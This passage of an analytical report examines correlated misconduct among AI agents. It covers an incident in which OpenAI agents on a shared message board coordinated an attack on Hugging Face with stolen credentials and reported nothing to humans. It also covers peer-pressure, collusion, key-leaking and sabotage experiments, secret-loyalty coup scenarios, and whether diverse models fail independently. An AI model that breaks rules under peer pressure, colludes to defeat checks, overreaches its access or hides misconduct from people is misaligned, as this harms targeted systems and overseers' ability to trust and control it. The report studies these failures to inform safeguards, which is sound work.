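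Early on July 12, many agents stopped at once, including all eleven identified in the analysis as the attack's main coordinators. The investigators think an outside process probably shut them down. Activity then fell sharply, but so many ordinary participants had also stopped that it is unclear whether removing only the coordinators would have ended the attack.

### Agents that held back

The investigators describe one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part. Another kept using stolen credentials but held back from restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, and obeyed when a fourth vetoed the idea as social engineering.

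The report gives no total for refusals. Since over 90 per cent of the 533 agents joined, at most about 50 did not, and some of those may have been busy with other work. Many participants noted that the attack was out of scope or questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did.

None of the agents reported the attack to a person. A search of all the transcripts found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting humans to misconduct, but none did. Some agents said that reporting was not their task or that they had no one to tell, though they did not look for a way to report. Others took their concerns to the board and treated the other agents as the proper authority.

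Approval from other copies can be worth very little. In one case, an agent announced a risky step and said it would proceed unless another agent vetoed it. It allowed about 40 seconds for objections, received none and took the step. An agency that counted other copies' consent as a second signature would need to know that those copies had read the request and did not share the motive behind it.

### How unusual the conditions were

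The impossible tasks gave many agents a reason to break the rules on the same day, and multi-day budgets gave them time to organise. An ordinary office would seldom give thousands of workers impossible tasks, but it is fairly common for one worker to lack a permission or a file and have no correct option except to report being stuck. One faulty configuration could put a whole fleet of agents in that position.

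OpenAI had deliberately switched off the filters that normally block hacking. Wijk and colleagues think these filters would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions, though they were not asked to assess this. But a filter designed to detect hacking might not have stopped the agents from exchanging messages.

One OpenAI researcher said that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. They may therefore have treated requests on the board as legitimate instructions, and if so, some of the apparent peer influence was misplaced obedience. That training makes the incident a poorer guide to models without it, but perhaps a better guide to planned teams of agents like the one at Army Cyber Command, since a team has to act on its members' messages.

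The investigators took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also say they were aware that treating OpenAI harshly might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, but they stand by their findings.

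### When the investigator is a copy of a participant

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), far too much for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5 per cent of the attackers had run on the same model. The investigators did not have access to the research model behind the rest. The estimate of 700 attackers and the table of reasons come from Sol's classifications.

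The Sol agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis that people could only spot-check. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face under an innocent-looking description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had another analysis agent review the case, it replied that the first analysis agent might have overstated the concern, because the attacker had obtained approval from the board.

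Wijk and colleagues say they "cannot rule out" that Sol lied or deliberately misled them. They noticed no specific lie but are not confident they would have detected one. They add that reading about agents working together against the rules might have made Sol more inclined to do the same. As a result, they are less confident in their account than they would be about a simpler incident that people could investigate by hand. Without AI help, though, they could not have covered so much material in the time they had.

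These doubts matter less for the timeline, which the investigators checked against 20 records supplied by OpenAI, and for the board's contents, which don't depend on Sol's interpretation. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans is less certain, because it relies on Sol's analysis and Sol was inclined to describe the agents charitably. But Sol's errors may not all bias the findings in the same direction, since the investigators also suspect that it exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were.

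Most of the attackers in this case ran on a different model from the analysts. An agency that used another copy of the same model to investigate its own fleet would face a more direct conflict of interest.

### The Check Point experiment

The security company Check Point tried to isolate the effect of peers in an experiment it announced on October 12, 2026, according to @IT's *「AIは仲間がルールを破ると自分も破る」 違反率98％の実験結果が人間過ぎた*. *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*, by Check Point research engineer Laurmaa, describes the design. An agent on a finance team had to write a report that required a file from a folder it was forbidden to open. It was supposed to report that it could not continue and request help. Ten teammates posted updates on a common message board, which the agent saw ahead of every step.

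Only the agent under test was a working model. The researchers wrote the teammates' messages so they could repeat each condition hundreds of times and change one thing at a time. In some runs, teammates argued for opening the folder. In others, they first agreed to obey the rule and later reported that they had reconsidered and opened it, without giving a reason or asking the agent to do the same.

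| What the teammates did | Violations without it | Violations with it |
|---|---|---|
| Insisted that the restriction no longer applied | 33% | 11% |
| Argued that the benefits outweighed the cost | 33% | 9% |
| Asked the agent to return a favour | 33% | 17% |
| One teammate reversed its position | 33% | 48% |
| Four teammates reversed | 44% | 74% |
| Eight teammates reversed | 44% | 98% |

Violations rose when teammates that had promised to comply changed their minds. They fell when teammates insisted, even though those teammates also claimed that several of them had already read the file, so seeing others break the rule was not enough by itself to increase violations. Laurmaa suggests that a reversal may seem to signal new information, while an argument is easier to recognise as pressure. The experiment cannot distinguish agents that infer from their colleagues' behaviour that a rule has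 changed from agents that follow the crowd, which is a different mistake.

In more than 400 violations that followed a reversal, the agent never cited a teammate as its reason, and in about 90 per cent of them it gave no explanation. An investigator who read only that agent's log would miss the influence of its peers. The reasons recorded in the Hugging Face transcripts may also leave out peer influence.

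Check Point sells a product that blocks unauthorised actions by agents, and Laurmaa's article ends by promoting it. The researchers also adjusted the scenario until the agent broke the rule about half the time, which left plenty of room for peers to change that rate. @IT warns that results from one model in one controlled scenario cannot show how often other agents would break rules at work. The use of scripted teammates is less of a concern, because messages from agents that had really opened the folder were just as influential in a follow-up test.

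If a team of ten real copies behaved like the tested agent, four or five would break the rule unprompted, given the starting rate of 44 per cent. Seeing this would raise the rate among the rest to about 76 per cent, and to about 96 per cent once seven or eight had broken the rule. Nearly the whole team would then break a rule that most of them would have kept if working alone.

A rare form of misconduct would start from a far lower rate, such as 1 per cent. If peers multiplied the odds by the same amounts, one reversal would raise that rate to about 1.9 per cent, and eight would raise it to about 39 per cent. Nobody has tested whether the effect carries over in this way. If it does, a single reversal seen by ten copies would add about 0.09 cases on average, far below the R of 1 at which misconduct keeps spreading. The same reversal on a board with 1,000 readers would add about nine.

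That last figure may wrongly assume that one reversal counts for as much among 1,000 teammates as among ten. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* describes experiments in which the majority had less influence on most models as groups grew, but the strongest models stayed coordinated in groups of over a thousand. Those experiments measured agreement on opinions, and agents may be less willing to follow a majority in breaking a rule.

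### Other tests of peer influence

Researchers at Stanford and Georgia Tech gave pairs of agents a rule that each could approve its partner's result only after seeing a complete log, but the logs were too long to send. Each pair earned a shared bonus for correct verdicts. Rzeczpospolita's *Boty wchodzą ze sobą w zmowę* reports that both partners came to break the rule in 94 per cent of the task sequences. Some pairs agreed openly to break it, and in others, one agent broke it first and the other followed. In a third group, both agents separately decided to ignore the rule without discussing it.

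All three routes defeated the check that each agent was supposed to provide, but only the first two involved contagion. Blocking messages about the rule would not have stopped pairs that broke it separately. The route varied with the model, so an agency would have to test its own model to learn whether separating agents would help. The agents were usually right about the tasks themselves, which makes this milder misconduct than approving bad work.

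The technology company AE Studio gave coding agents a faulty service to repair and a secret key to guard. A forum of 24 other agents had the solution but demanded the key and asked newcomers to run an untrusted script. TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* reports that agents gave up the key in 15 per cent of 181 trials and ran the script in 24 per cent, compared with 2 and 0 per cent on ordinary forums. GPT-6.1-Sol refused every request in 50 trials, but with that few trials its true rate of compliance in this situation could still be as high as about 6 per cent.

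A third study looked at three influences that an office agent might meet together: a fellow agent recommending that it skip a safety procedure, stored memory containing past exceptions, and a superior telling it to act first and get approval later. Researchers from New York University Abu Dhabi, McGill University and elsewhere ran 3,360 tasks with six models, according to *승인은 나중에 받자” 부추기자…AI 에이전트, 기밀정보 무단 공개* (송, 2026). Agents disclosed confidential information without permission in 16.5 per cent of cases with none of these influences, 60.1 per cent with two and 50.3 per cent with all three. These figures do not show how much of the increase came from the fellow agent.

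The clearest sign that agents can pick up bad behavior from others comes from a simulated town built by Emergence AI. Claude agents were peaceful when they lived only with one another but began to intimidate and steal when they shared the town with agents running on other models, according to Security Boulevard's *Researchers left AI agents alone in a virtual town* (2026). The Claude agents had the same weights in both settings, so the change must have come from the presence of the other agents or from some other difference between the two towns.

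### How copies treat a misbehaving teammate

Copies do not always go along with one another. *How Do AI Agents Handle a Traitor in Their Midst?*, by the blogger computationalphilosopher, describes a small experiment in which six agents on one OpenAI model studied random networks. One received secret instructions to distort the results. The model had refused direct orders to commit scientific fraud, so the instructions presented the distortions as proper scientific standards. The agents drew their roles at random in each run, apart from a fixed coordinator.

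When the others noticed a distortion, they began by objecting. In one run, the auditor read the saboteur's code before it had produced any data, found the problem, and reported it to the coordinator. The coordinator demanded a correction six times. The saboteur still refused, so the team submitted an incomplete study without the saboteur's data. In another run, the coordinator and the saboteur each wrote programs to undo the other's changes.

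The saboteur was more successful in other roles. As the analyst, it documented one distortion openly, and the auditor approved the distortion because the records were consistent. As the auditor, it used its authority to alter the others' code at least six times, and the final data contained its distortions. Its teammates objected even though they shared its model, but they were poor at detecting misconduct that looked like good procedure. The experiment had only six sabotage runs on one model, so it can show that these responses occur, but not how often.

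The research agents may have behaved differently from the Hugging Face agents because their motives differed. The research team had a task it could complete honestly, and only the saboteur had a reason to distort it. On the Hugging Face board, many agents had the same impossible task and stood to gain from the same cheat. The research agents also had a coordinator to report to, while the agents on the board had no obvious way to reach a person.

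AE Studio's results suggest that an agency should question its agents as well as give them a reporting channel. Of 43 agents that gave up the secret key, only 8 told their users without prompting, but all 43 admitted it when asked.

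## How independent human insiders are

The examples so far mostly assume that human insiders act independently of one another, but studies of real spies and thieves show that many had accomplices. In a few episodes, one recruiter or one event turned a large number of people against their organisation.

### Lone spies, pairs and rings

The fullest public records concern espionage. The Pentagon set up the Defense Personnel Security Research Center (PERSEREC) in 1986 after a run of spy cases, and the center has since kept a database of Americans who spied on their own country. Herbig and Wiskoff (2002) analysed 150 of them in *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001*.

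| | Alone | In a pair | In a group of three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of spies | 86 (57%) | 39 (26%) | 25 (17%) |
| Volunteered | 74% | 56% | 40% |
| Failed to pass any information before capture | 31% | 18% | 20% |
| Lasted five years or more, among those who passed information | 27% | 22% | 45% |

Friends and relatives did much of the recruiting. Of the 15 people recruited into a group, 8 came through a friend and 2 through family. John Walker, who sold Navy codes to the Soviet Union for 17 years, drew in his brother, his son and a friend. In West Germany, Sergeant Clyde Conrad first spied for Zoltan Szabo and then built his own ring. One of its members, Roderick Ramsay, recruited two more soldiers and paid them largely in marijuana and hashish. This is contagion in the same sense as among AI agents, since those two soldiers might never have spied if they had not known Ramsay.

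*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) extended the count to 209 people. Friends or family brought in 7 of the 33 recruits who began spying before 1980 and 11 of the 27 who began after 1989.

Even so, spying is extremely rare. Herbig and Wiskoff counted 35 Americans who spied or tried to in 1985, the peak year, when 4.3 million people held Defense Department clearances, or about 1 in 123,000. The figure is rough, because a quarter of the spies in the database had no clearance when they began and the count includes only cases that later became public. But even if nine in ten spies had escaped notice, the rate would be only about 1 in 12,000.

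### Private motives and shared ones

Herbig also recorded each person's main motive. "Divided loyalties" means a commitment to another country or cause, and "ingratiation" means a wish to please someone, such as a lover or relative.

| Main motive | Began 1947–79 | Began 1980–89 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 |
| Divided loyalties | 15 | 13 | 24 |
| Disgruntlement | 12 | 5 | 10 |
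| Ingratiation | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Thrills or recognition | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Two spies picked at random from the most recent group have a 30 per cent chance of sharing the same main motive. For the 1980s the chance is 45 per cent, because so many spied for money. Human motives therefore vary less than they would if each traitor acted for private, idiosyncratic reasons.

Insiders with the same motive can still have different triggers. Two people who sell secrets for money usually have separate debts, which come due at different times. Divided loyalties carry a greater risk of a shared trigger, because a war or crackdown abroad can stir everyone who cares about the country involved. But insiders are loyal to different countries. Since 1990, Americans have offered secrets to at least 13 countries, including China, Cuba, Israel and Taiwan, and a crisis in one would mean little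 to most people who sympathised with another.

### Who is missing from the records

All these figures cover only people who were found out. Herbig and Wiskoff warn that the government keeps some cases classified and has declined to prosecute others to avoid revealing secrets in court. The government became more willing to prosecute in the late 1970s, which accounts for part of the apparent surge in the 1980s. The count also depends on who qualifies as a spy. In *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration*, Nowrasteh (2021) counted 1,485 spies, including commercial ones, on US soil between 1990 and 2019, while Herbig lists 67 Americans who began spying between 1990 and 2015.

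It is hard to say whether the records understate or exaggerate collusion, because nobody has measured either of two opposing biases. Groups lasted longer than lone spies, which suggests that more groups may never have come to light. But investigators who catch one member of a ring often find the rest, whereas a lone spy has no partner who can give him away.

The main collection of workplace cases has the same problem. CERT, a team at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has gathered cases of insider fraud, sabotage and theft since 2001. According to CERT's *Appendix D. Insider Threat Database Structure*, the collection held more than 700 cases, and a US court had found the insider guilty in every one. The figures in Carnegie Mellon's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017) leave out cases that ended in dismissal or an out-of-court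 settlement, including any in which insiders worked together.

Most known spies had shown some behaviour of security concern, but Herbig and Wiskoff also had no comparison group, so they could not say how common such behaviour was among the millions of clearance holders who never spied.

### Collusion in banks and at nuclear sites

Collusion seems to be common where the reward is money. SEI told the House Financial Services Committee that almost half of the malicious insiders in its financial-services cases had worked with outsiders, and a third had recruited other insiders. About 10 per cent of its fraud cases involved organised crime, with average losses of $4 million. SEI (2012) examined 24 cases linked to organised crime and found that the gangs often used several insiders in different parts of an organisation, sometimes including managers. This defeats separation of duties, because the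 gang can have an insider at each step.

Estimates of how often insiders collude vary with what researchers count. Schaffer (2015), in *Employee Fraud Collusion Puts Companies at High Risk*, cites a study by a fraud examiners' association that found collusion in 45 per cent of incidents and up to 80 per cent of losses. Verizon's survey of data breaches found collusion in only 7 per cent of breaches in which employees misused their access. But that figure covers only collusion between different groups (employees, outsiders and business partners), so it excludes cases where two employees rob their firm together.

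Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, argue that managers of nuclear sites underestimate the risk that insiders will collude. In a survey they cite, most nuclear-security experts thought a single insider was a highly credible threat, but none thought the same of several insiders acting together. Yet about 10 per cent of cases in a RAND database of crimes that might resemble an attack on a nuclear site involved insider conspiracies. In 1998, a group of insiders at one of Russia's largest nuclear-weapons facilities tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for a bomb.

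The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which advises governments on nuclear security, recognises in its guidance that an insider may work with others, and recommends the two-person rule and separation of duties. It leaves each state to define the threat its sites must withstand. According to Bunn and Sagan, many sites plan for only one insider. They want sites to protect against a small group wherever possible and to run exercises in which a team looks for ways several insiders could steal material.

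Two insiders can also fail together without either being disloyal. In 2004, robbers took £26 million from the Northern Bank in Belfast, whose vault opened only if two managers worked together. The gang held both men's families hostage. One manager later stood trial, accused of taking part willingly, and was acquitted. The two-person rule gave no protection because the robbers put the same pressure on both managers on the same night. Vetting them for honesty could not have prevented this.

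### Many people, one cause

The largest cluster of spies in Herbig and Wiskoff's history predates their database. A few dozen Americans spied for the Soviet Union in the 1930s and several hundred during the Second World War. Intercepted Soviet cables contain code names for some 350 of them. Many had joined communist study groups during the Depression, when fascism was rising in Europe and the Soviet Union looked to them like the best hope of stopping it. These events were a common cause of their spying, and the study groups helped it spread from person to person. The network shrank quickly after 1945, when a courier, Elizabeth Bentley, went to the FBI and named other spies. So detection can be correlated too, which helps the defender.

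North Korea has created a modern cluster by placing its citizens in remote IT jobs under stolen identities. In 2025, a US court sentenced Christina Chapman for helping such workers get jobs at more than 300 US companies. She had kept a house full of laptops for them in Arizona. Each employer sees a single unremarkable contractor, but the contractors all answer to the same government. Most took the jobs to earn it wages. The FBI has warned that some now steal data and demand a ransom, and an order from Pyongyang could make others do so on the same day. Verizon describes criminal gangs that get people hired for large-scale fraud in much the same way.

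In Afghanistan, soldiers and police attacked and killed foreign troops who trained and fought beside them. *A Worst Practices Guide to Preventing Leaks, Attacks, Theft, and Sabotage* (Bunn and Sagan, 2018) includes these killings among its insider cases. The website Long War Journal counted 16 attacks in 2011 and 44 in 2012. The NATO commander, General John Allen, estimated in August 2012 that the Taliban was involved in about a quarter of the attacks. Many of the others appear to have arisen from personal quarrels and offence at foreign soldiers' conduct.

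Some insider attacks had a shared trigger. In February 2012, American personnel burned copies of the Quran at Bagram air base. Within days, Afghans in uniform had killed two American soldiers in eastern Afghanistan, and a gunman had shot dead two American officers inside the Interior Ministry in Kabul. NATO pulled its advisers out of every Afghan ministry. No evidence has emerged that the attackers plotted together, but they had heard the same news, just as many copies of a model might read the same bulletin.

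The bodyguards who murdered Indira Gandhi were reacting to the same event and had conspired. In June 1984, the Indian prime minister sent troops into the Golden Temple at Amritsar, the holiest Sikh shrine, to remove armed separatists. Officials then proposed moving her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter of her residence. She refused because she could not claim to lead a secular country while excluding one community from her own house. That October, two of those guards killed her. One was new, but the other had served her for years and was a personal favourite. Vetting each man separately would not have revealed the connection between them.

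Incentives can have the same effect without any ideology. In 2016, the bank Wells Fargo admitted that it had dismissed about 5,300 employees over five years for offences such as opening accounts customers hadn't asked for. The staff had sales targets that many found impossible to meet honestly. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face similarly had tasks that they could not complete in the prescribed way.

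### Mixed forces as a safeguard

Rulers who fear a coup have long tried to keep their armed men from all turning on them at once. James Quinlivan's *Coup-Proofing* (1999) describes how Iraq, Syria and Saudi Arabia kept a second force alongside the regular army, with its own commanders and often its own tribal or religious base. Several security agencies watched both forces and one another. A plotter in the army then has to win over or defeat people with different loyalties and grievances.

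In *Preventing Coups d'État* (2018), Erica De Bruin tested across many countries whether rulers can prevent coups by setting up rival forces. Coup attempts were more likely to fail where these forces existed, but the forces did not reliably deter officers from trying. Creating a new force made an attempt more likely over the following year, because the regular army resented the competition.

Dividing forces to prevent a coup also makes them less effective in war, because divided forces coordinate badly. *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars* (2011), by Ulrich Pilster and Tobias Böhmelt, found that states that did more to divide their forces in this way fought less well in wars between 1967 and 1999. Adding guards doesn't necessarily make a site safer either, because each guard is also an insider. In the RAND database that Bunn and Sagan cite, guards committed 41 per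 cent of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites.

Some rulers do the opposite and fill sensitive posts with people like themselves, expecting kinship to guarantee loyalty. Kristen Harkness, in *The Ethnic Army and the State* (2016), found that African leaders who tried to build armies from their own ethnic group often provoked coups by the officers they were pushing out. Sorting people by background also treats loyal people as suspects, which was Gandhi's objection. An agency that assigns different models to different jobs avoids that injustice.

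### Whether someone will object

Mixed forces protect a government only if some of their members refuse orders. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow ordered an assault on the Russian parliament building. Members of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to take part, other commanders hesitated, and the coup collapsed. Refusal by one person can achieve much less. In May 1989, General Xu Qinxian declined to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. His superiors removed him and sent his army in without him.

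Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale give some idea of how often people object to harmful orders. A man in a lab coat told volunteers to give a stranger what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. In the first published version, in 1963, each volunteer was alone with the experimenter, and 26 of 40 went on to the highest level. In a later version, two actors posing as fellow volunteers refused to continue, and only 4 of 40 volunteers went to the highest level. Under a two-person rule, a second person who would have obeyed alone may therefore still help, provided the first is willing to object.

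Co-workers report suspicious behaviour less dependably than official guidance calls for. Herbig and Wiskoff describe how staff at a naval air station in the Philippines noticed Michael Allen's constant photocopying and free spending and reported him. But colleagues of Jeffrey Carney, an Air Force sergeant who spied for East Germany, twice walked in on him photographing secret documents, apologised for disturbing him and left. In a national poll, Americans split evenly on whether people should report a co-worker's security violation at once or speak to the person first.

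Witnesses may also all keep quiet for the same reason, in which case several add little more protection than one. Major Nidal Hasan defended suicide bombers in front of colleagues and superiors for years before he shot 13 people dead at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009. All his official evaluations were positive. Bunn and Sagan explain that removing an officer was slow and burdensome, and that those around Hasan knew he would soon transfer elsewhere. The Army had therefore given officers with different characters the same incentive to do nothing.

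### Replacing the people who might refuse

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse to cooperate, and that this dependence has always limited what a small group can do. If AI systems can do the same jobs, a leader no longer needs those people's consent. The paper describes systems that are openly loyal to one person and others with a secret loyalty that someone has planted in training. If the loyalty is secret, thousands of apparently separate workers would serve a single conspirator, who would not have to recruit any of them.

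Davidson and his co-authors assume AI systems more capable and more trusted than those militaries now use. Identical copies could also make a coup harder. A model that reliably refuses unlawful orders would refuse them in every copy, and a commander could not replace one reluctant copy with a more willing one, as General Xu's superiors replaced him. Davidson and his co-authors therefore want developers to train models not to assist in coups and to let outsiders check for hidden loyalties. But whoever can retrain the model can remove the refusal from the whole fleet at once, which nobody can do with human soldiers.

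Few of the agents established on the message board stayed out of the Hugging Face attack, and none alerted a human. The attack therefore gives little reason to rely on agents to refuse when nobody has trained them to.

### Comparing people with copies

The espionage database gives a rough estimate of how much conspiracy adds to human risk. Each of the 24 spies in an all-American pair had one American accomplice. Five rings had more than one American member (seven, four, four, four and three), so each of those Americans had between two and six American accomplices. The average across all 150 spies is 0.72 American accomplices per spy.

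In the formula for the variance of the number of cases, the term (n − 1)ρ is approximately the number of extra offenders to expect once one is known. If conspiracy is the only source of correlation, the bracket is therefore

1 + (n − 1)ρ ≈ 1 + 0.72 = 1.72

The variance in the yearly number of spies would be 1.72 times what it would be if people acted independently, so the number would vary about 1.3 times as much (√1.72 ≈ 1.3). For the invented fleet of 10,000 copies with ρ = 0.1, the variance multiplier was about 1,000. Spread over 4.3 million clearance holders, 0.72 accomplices corresponds to a ρ of less than one in a million.

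The correlation is higher than that average among people who know each other well. Accomplices are usually friends, relatives or close colleagues, and organisations often pair close colleagues. If every accomplice came from a spy's 100 nearest contacts, a number chosen only for illustration, each contact would have a 0.7 per cent chance of being involved. This is about 900 times the rate for clearance holders in general, and it puts ρ among close contacts at around 0.007. With 20 contacts, ρ would be 0.036. Pairing people who don't know each other would therefore remove much of the human correlation. Shuffling AI copies does much less, because they can fail together without any prior contact.

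The estimate leaves out shared triggers, which the Afghan attacks can illustrate. If the attackers had been independent and the underlying rate constant, yearly totals averaging 30 would have a variance of about 30. The two yearly totals, 16 and 44, have a variance of 392, about 13 times as much. Two years are very little data, and part of the rise may reflect closer contact between the forces. Even in the worst year, only about 1 in 8,000 of the roughly 340,000 members of the Afghan army and police carried out an attack. By comparison, GPT-6 Astra completed its simulated supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs.

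Dividing one of these figures by the other would be misleading. The Afghan figure counts lethal, often suicidal, attacks by people in ordinary service. AISI built its simulation to bring out misconduct, and its agents had nothing to lose. When Milgram put all his volunteers in a situation designed to produce harmful obedience, 65 per cent complied, which is within the range for models in comparable tests. People look far more independent than copies when the misconduct is a private betrayal, but much less independent when the pressure comes from an authority they all obey.

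No study has measured ρ in the same way for people and for copies. An agency could do so on a small scale by sending pairs of clerks and pairs of copies the same forged but plausible order to release a restricted file, then counting how often both members of a pair comply.

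## Whether mixing different models restores independence

Pairing clerks who have never met removes much of the correlation between human insiders. For AI agents, the nearest equivalent is to pair different models. An agency could run half its agents on one developer's model and the rest on a rival's. It could also use different companies' models for a two-person check, with one proposing a sensitive action and the other having to approve it. Either arrangement helps only if the two models go wrong on different occasions.

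### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers also hoped that separately written programs would fail independently. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978 according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), several teams write the same program separately and the computer takes a majority vote of the results. With three versions, two correct ones outvote a mistake in the third. The method was expensive and was used mostly in safety-critical systems, but people have begun to experiment with it again because language models now write code cheaply.

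*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random cases before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared the results with those of another program, which had already been tested on several million.

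Twenty-three of the programs were right in more than 99.9 per cent of cases, including six that never failed, and the other four were right in more than 99 per cent. Yet in some cases eight programs failed together. If failures were independent, the chance of that happening even once in the million cases would be less than one in a billion, even with every program as unreliable as those figures allow. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level, in a conclusion that the engineer Jack Ganssle quotes on his blog.

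The students had named surprisingly similar parts of the problem as the hardest, so working separately did not stop them from making mistakes in the same places. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to reduce the faults that caused shared failures.

The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had only a few months' work experience. Knight and Leveson also counted failures in the same test case as shared even if two programs gave different wrong answers, which a system that compares outputs would notice. Supporters of the method objected, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing the work. Later experiments found that several versions together were considerably more reliable than one, though far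 less reliable than if they had failed independently.

### Differences chosen on purpose

The students differed from one another only by accident. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, asked what happens when teams use deliberately different methods. Let θ_A be the chance that a program written by method A fails on a given input, and θ_B the same for method B. Averaging over all inputs gives

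P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

where p_A and p_B are the average failure rates. The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. When the two methods are the same, the covariance is simply the variance, as it is for copies of one model.

Suppose there are two equally common kinds of input. A program built with method A fails on 2 in 1,000 inputs of one kind and never on the other, so its average failure rate is 1 in 1,000. If a program built with method B has the same weakness, both programs fail together on 2 inputs in a million, twice as many as independence predicts. If its weakness is in the other kind of input, they never fail together. Deliberately different methods can therefore produce fewer joint failures than independence predicts, at least in theory. Littlewood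 and Miller gave less guidance on how to achieve this, and for systems that need two of three versions to agree, they found no simple best way to choose the methods.

Two AI models would be good checks on each other if, for example, one leaked files when it found evidence of a crime and the other leaked them when it learned it was going to be replaced. Neither would be likely to approve the other's leak. But developers don't design their models to complement a rival's. They train them on much of the same public text and towards similar ideas of good conduct, so the models are more like students working from one specification than teams using deliberately different methods.

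An agency would also struggle to prove that it had found a good pair. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption when failures have to be extremely rare. If each of two models approves 1 in 1,000 harmful requests and they are independent, both will approve 1 in a million. To confirm that rate with 95 per cent confidence, the agency would have to test about 3 million harmful requests and find none that both models approved. The requests would also have to resemble those an attacker would send.

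### How often different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how hundreds of models answered multiple-choice questions. For the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, it counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

| Set of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, on average | Expected from random choice |
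|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Sharing a developer added only 2 percentage points to this agreement on the Helm leaderboard and 7 on the Hugging Face one. More accurate models agreed more, even when they came from different companies. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the team knew of no public statement linking the two models. An agency that bought both might get little more diversity than if it had bought one.

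The same team simulated a job market in which 20 employers each picked a model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers had ranked people independently, the figure would have been 0.75^20, or 0.3 per cent. Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, in which case it was correct for every model to rank them low.

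*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a different measure. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with other developers' models in the same group. After they corrected for chance agreement, the overlap in mistakes was larger among the more capable models. Faulty answer keys could explain part of this, since capable models that gave the right answer would be marked wrong together.

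Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge whether other models' answers were correct. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the team controlled for the accuracy of the models being judged. One of Alibaba's Qwen models judged a smaller Qwen model right 71 per cent of the time, but a more accurate Llama model right only 67 per cent of the time. This is a problem for a two-person check, because an AI checker is most likely to miss the errors it would have made itself.

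Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. These figures overstate how alike the models are, because an event nobody could have predicted pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction.

### Measuring difference with a compression program

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) conclude from Kim's and Goel's papers that developer labels are a weak guide to independence, and they look for a better one. Their method needs no access to a model's weights. They collected 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, and used a file-compression program to measure how different the answers were.

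A compression program shortens a text by exploiting patterns in it. If two texts share patterns, the program can compress them together into less space than it needs for each separately. Writing C(x) for the compressed length of text x, and C(xy) for that of the two texts joined together, the distance between them is

distance = (C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / the larger of C(x) and C(y)

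If the texts compress to 600 and 500 bytes separately and 1,100 together, they share nothing the program can use, and the distance is (1,100 − 500) / 600 = 1. If they compress to 650 together, the distance is 0.25.

Two texts can also look different merely because one uses more punctuation or rarer letters. Tieman and Markou therefore shuffled the bytes of each answer, measured the distances again, and kept only the part of the original distance that the distance between the shuffled texts did not predict. This step was essential because, without it, pairs that looked more different shared slightly more mistakes.

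They then tested the models on ten benchmarks. For each of the 703 pairs, they took the questions that at least one model got wrong, counted how often both gave the same wrong answer, and corrected for chance. On all ten benchmarks, pairs whose writing differed more shared fewer mistakes. The average correlation was −0.216 (95 per cent interval −0.309 to −0.122) after they controlled for the models' capability and how similar their answers were in meaning.

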